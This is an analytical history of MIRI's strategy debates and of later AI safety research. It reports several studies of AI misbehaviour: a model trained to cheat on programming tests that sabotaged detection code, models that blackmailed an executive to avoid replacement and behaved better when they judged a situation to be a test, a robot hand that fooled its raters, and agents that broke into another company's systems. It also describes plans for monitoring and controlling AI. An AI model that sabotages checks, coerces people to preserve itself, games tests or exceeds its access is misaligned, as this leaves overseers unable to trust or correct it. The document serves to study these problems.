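The Singularity Institute had already described its ideal recruits in a 2012 plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. They would be about as good at mathematics as medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They would also be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and too committed to leave for Google or a hedge fund and take what they knew with them. The institute called them "superhero mathematicians" and conceded that there might be close to zero such people on Earth.

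The Institute would therefore have to create some. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to change, so recruiters would start with people who had it and teach them about AI risk and rationality. They would keep the few who became deeply committed, and give the best of those a three-month trial.

Readers argued about how much Olympiad success predicts. One gold medallist doubted that it predicted much, having hardly used mathematics since university, and reported that in twenty years nobody had made contact to offer work because of the medal. Another commenter replied that contests produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. That is a reasonable case for using contests to find mathematical talent, but such talent was only one item on the Institute's list.

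Wei Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky had quoted, objected that the plan seemed to call for one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians. He asked how the others would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes. He thought that being unable to find a second philosophical thinker would be reason enough for the Institute not to build the team. Another reader warned that studying mathematics improves people who already have a talent for philosophy but turns everyone else into mathematicians. Muehlhauser's earlier post had explicitly asked for philosophers, but the recruiting plan hardly mentioned them.

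### One careful project or a public good

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to discuss MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he often agreed with the other two that MIRI was doing the wrong things, but was not sure what it was doing. Steinhardt was then a computer science graduate student at Stanford and Amodei a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, according to the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript. MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript, so it does not always give the speakers' exact words.

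Early in the full transcript (MIRI, 2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to produce public goods, meaning results that any developer could use. Yudkowsky had little hope for public goods. He could not imagine going to an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. He said the project that succeeded did not have to be in "MIRI's basement", but it would have to be far more concerned about safety from the beginning than any existing project. He was therefore gathering people to do the research rather than to influence somebody else.

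Secrecy was another reason for a single project. Yudkowsky guessed that only 10% of the work would go into defining the machine's goals properly, and the rest into building an AI rigorous enough to keep those goals while it improved itself. Much of the knowledge needed to build it could also help someone build an unsafe AGI. Muehlhauser thought the real disagreement might be about how much of the problem researchers could safely tackle in public.

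Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for MIRI's team. He wanted Friendly AI to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people. Yudkowsky said he would like this plan more if he could picture how everyone would learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often with governments in charge.

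Yudkowsky doubted that governments would understand the danger from AI. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to grasp: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought officials would stop understanding somewhere after engineered viruses. Amodei replied that NASA took asteroids seriously, and that the American defence research agency DARPA had at one time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. These examples show that officials can act on unfamiliar risks, but neither involved stopping rival developers from finishing first, which was Yudkowsky's main worry. Karnofsky's plan for a large open field would also spread the knowledge that MIRI wanted to protect, and he did not resolve this problem.

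### Mathematicians or machine learning researchers

Muehlhauser hoped that technical problems would attract exceptionally intelligent people who would then think about strategy too, and he was inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. Steinhardt thought this was too simple, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the best ones for this problem. Karnofsky suspected that MIRI was courting whichever academics would pay attention to it, and thought it should spend more time with people who worked on AI.

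The discussion of the Löbian obstacle partly supports him. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say several times that this was not a big obstacle to AI, and had assumed he meant it was a small one. Yudkowsky explained that it might not be an obstacle at all, since the theory that finally worked might never run into it. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", so other people could start on it, and he found it extremely hard to separate out any other piece of the problem for them. The problem MIRI was best known for was therefore chosen partly because of the kind of people who could work on it.

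Steinhardt was much more interested in how a machine could learn what to value. He suggested imagining an AI with unlimited computing power and asking how it could acquire a utility function that it did not know at the start. Yudkowsky liked problems of this type but could state none of them as precisely as the Löbian obstacle. He believed that he had to do most of the work on a problem himself before anyone else would finish it. Amodei thought it would be enough to explain clearly in English why the problem mattered, because people were clever enough to do the rest. Steinhardt agreed with Yudkowsky on this point, since academics like problems that they can easily turn into a paper.

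As a trial, Yudkowsky proposed designing an agent that can rewrite itself but has no reason to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that runs any algorithm but stops whenever a certain input changes from zero to one. Yudkowsky objected that this described the computer, not the mind running on it, which would build itself a new computer without the button as soon as it could. Steinhardt next proposed an agent that maximizes utility while always obeying the button. Yudkowsky pointed out that it could follow this rule perfectly and still block anyone who reached for the button. Steinhardt agreed, and said that the full problem depended on other problems that researchers should solve first.

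The exchange partly supports both men. Steinhardt brought methods from ordinary computer science for proving that programs always obey certain rules, and he quickly found which part of the problem those methods covered. But the two needed a long conversation just to agree on what the problem was, so MIRI could hardly expect to recruit many computer scientists by publishing a list.

Steinhardt returned to this in a follow-up conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014. According to the summary by MIRI (2014), he said that differences in culture and communication kept researchers away from MIRI more than the number of steps in its argument did. He would start from the harm that badly engineered systems do, and add that people were increasingly relying on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted an introduction along these lines called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some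 people were not excited about it.

### Whether safety can come later

Who should do the work also depended on when safety has to be built into the design. If researchers can add it late, the people to recruit are those already building ordinary AI systems. If it has to be there from the start, someone needs to control the whole project.

In October, Muehlhauser had said that engineers structure safety-critical software quite differently from a program that only has to work well. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other specialised methods, which nobody would design with safety in mind. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later developers can add it. Building it in from the beginning would take the least technical work but far more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the developers before they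 start. This would have been awkward for MIRI, which believed that safety had to come first and had just cut its outreach.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a vision system into a Friendly AI if Google built it within 10 or 20 years, it was about as good as human vision, and it used statistical methods that nobody fully understood from the inside. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was much more nervous about any part that chose actions, especially if those actions included rewriting the machine. He thought a safe design could borrow parts from mainstream AI, but that nobody could take a finished system and add safety afterwards.

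He treated beliefs and goals differently because a machine can discover that a belief is wrong. If it thinks that objects fall upwards, its predictions fail. But if an error changes a tenth of its goals, nothing it observes in the world will reveal the error.

Steinhardt expected companies to work on goals anyway, because they would want AI to do things that are hard to specify by hand. Researchers already had programs that inferred an expert driver's goals from their driving. Yudkowsky noted that people had sorted the roads into smooth, bumpy and slippery for these programs in advance, and said he would be very impressed by a program that formed the concept of slipperiness by itself. When he asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years.

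Karnofsky still held his 2012 view that researchers should wait for better AI tools. The group also argued at length about whether to rely on proofs or statistical testing.

### Lone geniuses and ordinary academics

The critics asked Yudkowsky what he could do that good academics could not. He said he did not fully know, because if he could describe the skill precisely, he would have written exercises for it. He thought part of it was attacking his own ideas, as computer security specialists do. He said that when he started, he invented and rejected about ten theories before publishing one, and that one was bad too. Other people who proposed ways to make AI friendly, he said, did not seem to reject even their first ten.

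Karnofsky replied that scientists criticise their own work all the time. If they were careless about Friendly AI, he thought, it was probably because they did not take it seriously yet, and they would do better once the field had some standing. He agreed that Yudkowsky had one rare quality, choosing a problem because it mattered, but said academics did not need it if something else drew them to the problem.

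Amodei thought the argument was circular. All of Yudkowsky's evidence came from Friendly AI, whose importance was part of the dispute. The subject was also too small to have fifty good academics to compare him with. Amodei asked for an example from any other field in which Yudkowsky had the skill and others lacked it, but did not get one. Steinhardt added that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people by whether they agreed with things he found obvious. Steinhardt thought the specific proposals people made in their first hundred hours on the subject revealed little about their promise, and that MIRI should look for more general abilities. MIRI's own definition of an expert also counts against Yudkowsky's argument, since it required superior performance on tasks that others could judge.

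Yudkowsky answered that he did not care whether he was special. He said he had observed that nobody else was making progress, and would happily admit his mistake if the National Security Agency had a secret project far ahead of MIRI's. He also thought that Fallenstein, after many weeks on the problems, might be starting to develop the skill. This position is more modest than the one his critics attacked, because it allows that other people can learn to do the work, though it suggests that they learn slowly.

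Yudkowsky suggested that he expected Friendly AI to be harder than Karnofsky did, although he had no good theory of why other people made so little progress on it. Karnofsky had assumed that he was the one who thought the problem harder, and reasoned that it was beyond a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. Whether a small team or a large field should work on the problem depends on whether researchers can divide it into parts, not on how difficult it is. The attempt with the shutdown button had shown how hard it was to divide.

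### Whether a small team would stay sane

In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Wei Dai worried less about a small team's talent than about its judgement. Even a cautious version of the Institute's plan, in which a team would first investigate whether anyone could build a Friendly AI safely, seemed risky to him. The team might overestimate itself, or refuse to give up because it had already put in so much work. Its members might grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If most of them decided to stop, the rest could leave and start their own AGI project with what they had learned.

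Readers suggested safeguards. One pointed to a group writing software for NASA, whose testers had a semi-hostile relationship with its programmers. Another described how cryptographers choose a standard by having dozens of teams submit designs and then attack one another's work, but doubted that a Friendly AI organisation would have the resources to do this.

A third reader borrowed a method from publishing. Two proofreaders check the same book separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors they both missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the first has caught two-thirds of the second's errors. If the first also caught two-thirds of all the errors, the book contains about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same errors, and another reader cited research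 in which separate software teams did not fail independently. Recruits who had all learned to reason at the same workshops, and about AI from the same few people, would be especially likely to share their mistakes.

Muehlhauser replied in 2013 that MIRI was still years away from having such a team. MIRI's two leaders also disagreed about what the team was for. Muehlhauser was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should ever try to build a Friendly AI, and considered it very unlikely that any nonprofit would do so before the rest of the world built AGI. In the meantime, he saw value in gathering talented young people and giving them concrete problems.

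This did not reassure Wei Dai. He thought every safeguard would at least double the cost and slow the careful team down while careless ones carried on. He worried that mathematicians who came for the puzzles might drift into making AI more capable, and asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided the work was dangerous. He also complained that Yudkowsky and Shulman had not written down much of their strategic thinking, so outsiders could not check it. Muehlhauser agreed this was a problem. He had been trying to get them to write it down since 2011, and said paying them more would not make them faster.

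In 2013, Wei Dai argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that a Friendly AI would need correct answers to many different philosophical questions, and that, judging by past attempts to answer such questions, a team that believed it had all the answers would very probably be wrong. The same is true of a large academic field, but a field at least contains people with a professional interest in finding the mistakes.

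### How the staffing turned out

At the end of 2013, MIRI employed one full-time researcher. The most recent count of the whole field, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work. Its author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical staff doubled in three years, but their share of the total fell from three-quarters to a little over half.

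The non-technical figure is probably too high because it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A commenter who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with governing the most advanced AI, which would reduce the 25 to about six.

Even so, the field looks much more like the one Karnofsky wanted than like a single careful team. Yudkowsky had based his plan on the observation that almost nobody was working on the problem, and he wrongly expected this to continue. But the number of researchers does not establish whether a large field could finish before someone built an AGI.

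## From theorems to experiments on trained models

When Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met their three critics in October 2013, they also argued about what kind of evidence could show that an AI was safe. Steinhardt thought statistical testing could provide much of it. Yudkowsky replied that test results would become weak evidence once the system grew far more capable or rewrote itself. Over the following decade, experiments became the main form of technical work in the field, and researchers can now test Yudkowsky's objection on trained models.

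### What a test can guarantee

According to MIRI's transcript, Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust any statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them for exactly what they covered. If a barrel's contents never change and 1,000 random draws from it all turn out fine, he would accept that the next draw has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong.

Even that is a little generous, because a system that fails once in every 333 uses still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests in a row. A tester who wants 95% confidence can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. In general, *n* tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/*n*, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests. The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the tests as closely as one draw from the barrel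 resembles another.

Yudkowsky expected this assumption to fail. He imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so its programmers watch it do this 10,000 times in a row and conclude that nothing is wrong. Once it is powerful enough, it covers its surroundings with smiley faces instead.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. It would need a detailed model of what makes people smile, and Amodei thought it strange that anyone would give a machine like that such a brittle goal. Steinhardt argued that because the world keeps changing, an AI that relied on superficial patterns would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between a happy person and a smiley face, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had seen only its behaviour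 and could not look inside.

Amodei summed up the dispute as one about how to react to complexity, with Yudkowsky wanting to try harder for formal guarantees and Steinhardt wanting to think in more statistical terms. Yudkowsky partly objected. He thought ordinary logic described the outside world badly, and he wanted to prove things about how the machine reasons and use probability to describe the world itself. Muehlhauser added that engineers who send a robot to Mars use tests, proofs and spare hardware together, but Yudkowsky did not believe testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence.

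He also said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's chances if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually, so that people could plot them on neat charts before the worst one arrived. But he expected a sudden jump, so his case against testing rested partly on a forecast about the speed of AI progress, the subject of his debate with Hanson.

### From thought experiments to learned preferences

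In 2015, the organiser of a LessWrong reading group on Yudkowsky's essays left the site in protest at its methods. The organiser's post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, criticises the essays for drawing firm conclusions about AI from thought experiments alone, and contrasts this with research on asteroids. Astronomers built telescopes to find which asteroids cross the Earth's orbit, sent probes to learn what they are made of, and fired projectiles on test ranges to measure the damage an impact would do. The organiser wanted similar evidence about how AI systems form their models of the world and how well people can confine them. Yudkowsky's game with the boxed AI did not count as such evidence, in the organiser's view, because it had little to do with how anyone might really build or control an AGI.

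One reader replied that experiments are great when possible, but nobody can compare universes with a MIRI to universes without one. People who insist on experiments may also end up studying whatever is easiest to test. The reader added that the asteroid comparison was itself an argument by analogy, which the post had condemned. Still, the reader liked the idea of estimating how many of the claims in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* someone could test with few resources. The organiser had named good questions but not described an experiment that anyone could start.

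*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two others, 2016) describes several ways machine learning systems could cause accidents, using an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking things. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might stop looking. It has to learn from people who cannot check everything it does, and to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into a power socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

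For each of these problems, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments on existing systems. The robot that stops looking is a milder version of Ring and Orseau's agent with its delusion box. The example of the office and the factory makes Yudkowsky's worry about a change of context measurable, since a researcher can train a program in one setting and count its mistakes in another. The measurements cover only changes that somebody has thought of, which is much less than Yudkowsky wanted.

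A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how a program could learn a goal that nobody had written down. An agent tries things out in a simulated world. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If it scores the clips *R*₁ and *R*₂, it takes the probability that the person prefers the first to be

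e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

A two-point lead, for example, means about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made, while the agent learns to behave in ways that score highly.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. This was a small working version of Hibbard's 2012 proposal that machines should learn values from data. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

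The method also failed when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. This supports Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that a machine which learned what people approve of would also learn all the ways to fool them. But the work also went as Steinhardt expected. The researchers noticed the trick, and because the robot hand was harmless, they were able to add lines to the picture so that people could judge depth, and carry on.

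### Verdicts on MIRI's theorems

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good MIRI's mathematics was. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about assigning probabilities to statements that are too laborious to prove, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah, and two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The result not yet written up, logical induction, was still confidential, so Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

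Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. A paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar was a clear exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Another paper got very mixed reviews. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

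Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for giving anything included MIRI's early work explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values, and the chance that the reviewers had misjudged the mathematics.

The advisers were well qualified but not neutral. All four had just helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different research programme, and two of them had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. He had also worked on MIRI's theorems, which is partly why Open Philanthropy avoided older results. Open Philanthropy also asked for the selection to favour newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add.

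MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, their low rating is weak evidence against the work, but donors also had hardly any way to tell progress from failure. The advisers' judgement about relevance looks better in hindsight, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are built with deep learning.

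The next year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that a main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher. This one opinion made a large difference because so few people could assess the research. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after hearing from its advisers, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

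### MIRI's turn to software, and its failure

By then MIRI was running experiments of its own. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described a programme begun in 2017 that built software to test the researchers' intuitions. It ran alongside agent foundations and employed engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. Soares thought an AGI built with existing methods would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its reliability.

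These experiments had a different purpose from those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Soares judged them by how much they contributed to "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts and passed them on. He thought researchers in 2018 were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal.

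The comparison explains why MIRI valued results with no practical use, but progress of this kind is hard to check. Mathematicians can show that they understand infinity by proving theorems that others accept. Soares admitted that people would have to recognise MIRI's deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI had also decided to keep most new research private by default, so few outsiders could read the arguments.

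Two years later, MIRI gave up on the programme as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because progress was slow and he thought AGI might arrive before the work was finished.

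MIRI had failed to turn this style of thinking into a practical alternative to deep learning, but that did not settle whether the theorems of 2013 and 2014 were valuable. It continued its work on agent foundations, and in the same update it praised two new mathematical frameworks, one for describing agents and one for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is correct. The failure was still a serious loss for the theoretical programme. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that developers might need a theory before they could build a system that anyone could align, and this had been MIRI's most direct attempt to build on such foundations.

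### How the field judged theory by 2024

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, nine said it had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, chiefly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Four made a similar complaint about the field's research, though mostly about past work, and two people criticised MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI.

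The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach. Several people at MIRI declined or were unavailable, so nobody could speak for the organization. The numbers are also minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone.

Evan Hubinger, who had done research at MIRI, defended its earlier approach in his interview. He said that when MIRI did most of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was now all empirical, but that this had been much less clear three or four years before. His defence is fair for 2013, but by 2017 researchers had learned something useful from preference experiments on simple agents, although these could not show how a general-purpose model would behave.

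Alex Turner, another interviewee, thought chatbots had already weakened the old argument about a genie that takes every request literally. A modern chatbot usually does what the user had in mind, even when the request leaves out most details. This is evidence for Steinhardt and Amodei's point about the smiling AI, that a capable system would need a good grasp of what people mean. It does not answer Yudkowsky's reply that a machine can understand people and still pursue different goals.

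The interviewees also disagreed about which experiments to do. Six were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing internally, while two had doubts about it. Four preferred to test models' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra guessed that behavioural tests could provide up to 85% of what people need, and she saw no comparable progress in interpretability. Hubinger thought that only interpretability could completely rule out deception. He was applying to real networks Yudkowsky's complaint that programmers who see only behaviour may misunderstand what they have built.

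### Google DeepMind's plan

Researchers at Google DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI, have treated the choice between theory and experiment as a matter of timing. Their paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that some theoretical approaches could give stronger and more general guarantees. But the researchers doubt that these approaches will be ready in time, since they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore prefer methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training process, even if those methods are imperfect.

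The plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does what they intend, using AI systems to help people judge work they cannot check alone. Then they assume that this may have failed, and they limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's alarms to train the model, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it.

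All this depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call continuity. They expect no large jumps in what AI can do as long as developers increase computing power and research effort gradually, though progress may still be very fast in calendar time. They think a single jump from a chatbot to a machine that could replace all human workers would very likely cause a major unforeseen problem. If abilities grow in smaller steps, researchers can test their methods at each step and correct them before the next.

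This is close to the condition under which Yudkowsky said he would be more optimistic. So far the assumption looks reasonable, because people have seen many harmful or deceptive behaviours in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. But besides gradual improvement in abilities, the plan needs dangerous behaviour to appear while people can still recognise and survive it. The plan also covers only part of what worried MIRI, since Shah and colleagues leave to later research both new risks from superintelligence and goals that drift over time.

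### A model that learned to cheat

Ring and Orseau had left open whether training produces reward maximisers. Turner said in his interview that some trained systems may pursue reward, but that researchers must establish this by experiment and cannot assume it of every system that learns from reward.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran an experiment of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a language model further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with the signal that normally means success. They then trained the model on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real products, choosing tasks on which they knew these tricks would work, and rewarded it whenever the tests appeared to pass.

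As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with imaginary criminals and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The experimenters next trained the model to behave well in ordinary conversations. This worked, but the model was still misaligned when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. Anyone who had tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Yudkowsky had expected such a failure when a machine became superintelligent, but this one occurred when the model merely switched from conversations to agent tasks.

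When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear. This result was harder to predict from theory, because a pure reward maximiser should not care whether anyone approves of its methods. The model seems to have learned something more like a view of what kind of system it was, although this is an interpretation. MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the cheating likely by supplying the tricks and picking tasks with weak tests, so their 12% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary models commit sabotage.

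### Safety cases

Experiments like this one produce many separate findings, and a developer still has to decide whether together they show that a system is safe. One method for deciding is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

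Shah and colleagues describe two arguments that a developer could make about misuse. The simpler one is that a model cannot help anyone do serious harm, because it fails tests of the necessary skills. If the model does have those skills, the developer needs the second argument, which is that its safeguards work. To test this, a "red team" plays the attackers and tries to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may try much harder than the team can, so the developer compensates by telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or by weakening the safeguards. This method measures how difficult an attack is, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how this difficulty relates to the overall risk.

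Safety cases bring argument back into technical work. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel could only compare intuitions about imaginary machines, but the writer of a safety case has to state which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and other people can then run experiments to try to disprove them.

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed training to wait for this sort of evidence. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who expected the pace of AI development to depend increasingly on confidence in safety. OpenAI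 restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. That month it also put forward a proposal for safety cases.

The pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would be scored, which is uncomfortably similar to seizing control of a reward signal, though not the same. The test itself also did harm, a problem the 2013 debate had not covered because Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had argued about whether a test would be informative.

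### When models recognise a test

A tester can't reliably predict a system's behavior from a random sample of cases if the system can tell which cases are tests and behaves differently on them. Some car makers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and made engines run cleanly only during them. A language model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial.

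Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a blackmail experiment. The researchers gave a model control of a fictional company's email account and a goal to pursue. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was the obvious way to stop him. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

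The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

If these statements reflect what drives the model's behaviour, a tester whose scenarios all looked like tests would have measured a blackmail rate about eight times too low. The experiment does not quite prove this. Every trial was a test, and the model's belief was not assigned at random, so something else in its reasoning may have led to both the belief and the blackmail. The model might also have treated the obvious tests as fiction, in which nobody gets hurt whatever it does. Even so, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test no longer means much unless the tester can show that the model treated the situation as real.

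Yudkowsky expected tests to mislead people when an AI became superintelligent. A model can recognise a test long before then, which strengthens his objection. However, there is less reason for his pessimism, because researchers discovered the problem by experiment, in models that were not yet dangerous enough to exploit it fully. They can now try to make tests more realistic, or look inside a model for signs that it has recognised one.

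There is also some evidence that safety improvements on tests can carry over to actual use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models it had improved on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely after release. This is a company's account of its own products, and it concerns models of roughly the same ability before and after release. It supports Steinhardt's view for small changes in ability but does not test the large change that Yudkowsky worried about.

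### What is left for theory

One of the few detailed defences of the theorem programme since 2025 came from a MIRI employee, speaking only personally, in a comment on the forum post *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025). By then MIRI had moved from technical research to communication and policy. The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time, because it produced a lot of good research and its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but said that essentially nothing came of it.

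Influencing how people talk is an achievement, though a smaller one than MIRI had hoped for. Researchers who test whether a model tampers with its reward or resists replacement are looking for behaviour that Omohundro, Ring, Orseau and MIRI's researchers described before any system showed it. The reader who defended theory on LessWrong in 2015 had made the general point that people cannot learn from experiments which hypotheses are worth testing.

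A stronger argument for doing more theory now is that the tests measure only behaviour. A model can have low blackmail and sabotage rates because it has good goals or because it detects that it is being watched. To tell these apart, researchers need the measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" that Levine asked for. A mathematician who found such a definition could give it directly to people who can test it on models, which nobody at MIRI could do in 2013.

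## How forecasting regained a place

While technical researchers moved from theorems to experiments, others turned forecasting into an organised activity with paid staff, repeated surveys and published scores. Armstrong and Sotala had complained in 2012 that people who predicted the date of AGI waited decades to find out whether they were right. The new forecasters partly avoided this wait by predicting things they could measure within a year or two, but they still had to work out what those measurements implied about AGI.

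### Surveys and computing power

In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with three collaborators, asked machine learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median answer of 40 years for an even chance of this.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then all jobs together. Their median for machines doing every job was 90 years, 50 years later than the first answer for machines doing every task. This is inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. Other respondents were asked for the probability that machines able to do every task would exist in 40 years. Their median was 30%, rather than the 50%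 implied by the first answer. Different people answered each version, so these gaps do not mean that individuals contradicted themselves, but they make the dates of little use for planning.

The survey was better evidence about what researchers thought of the risk. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11% thought the field gave it too much priority. These answers were more useful than a few public debates for judging whether concern about AI was a fringe view.

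Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried a different method in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, based on comparisons with biology. These ranged from the computation one brain does while a person grows up to the computation all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, to find the year when somebody could afford the training. Her median estimate was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

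The roboticist Hans Moravec had reasoned similarly in 1988. He predicted the growth of computing power quite accurately but misjudged how much strong AI would need, and so expected it by about 2010. Cotra spread her estimate over a huge range of possible requirements and set out each assumption separately, so critics could attack them one at a time, but she still had to guess how much computation is enough.

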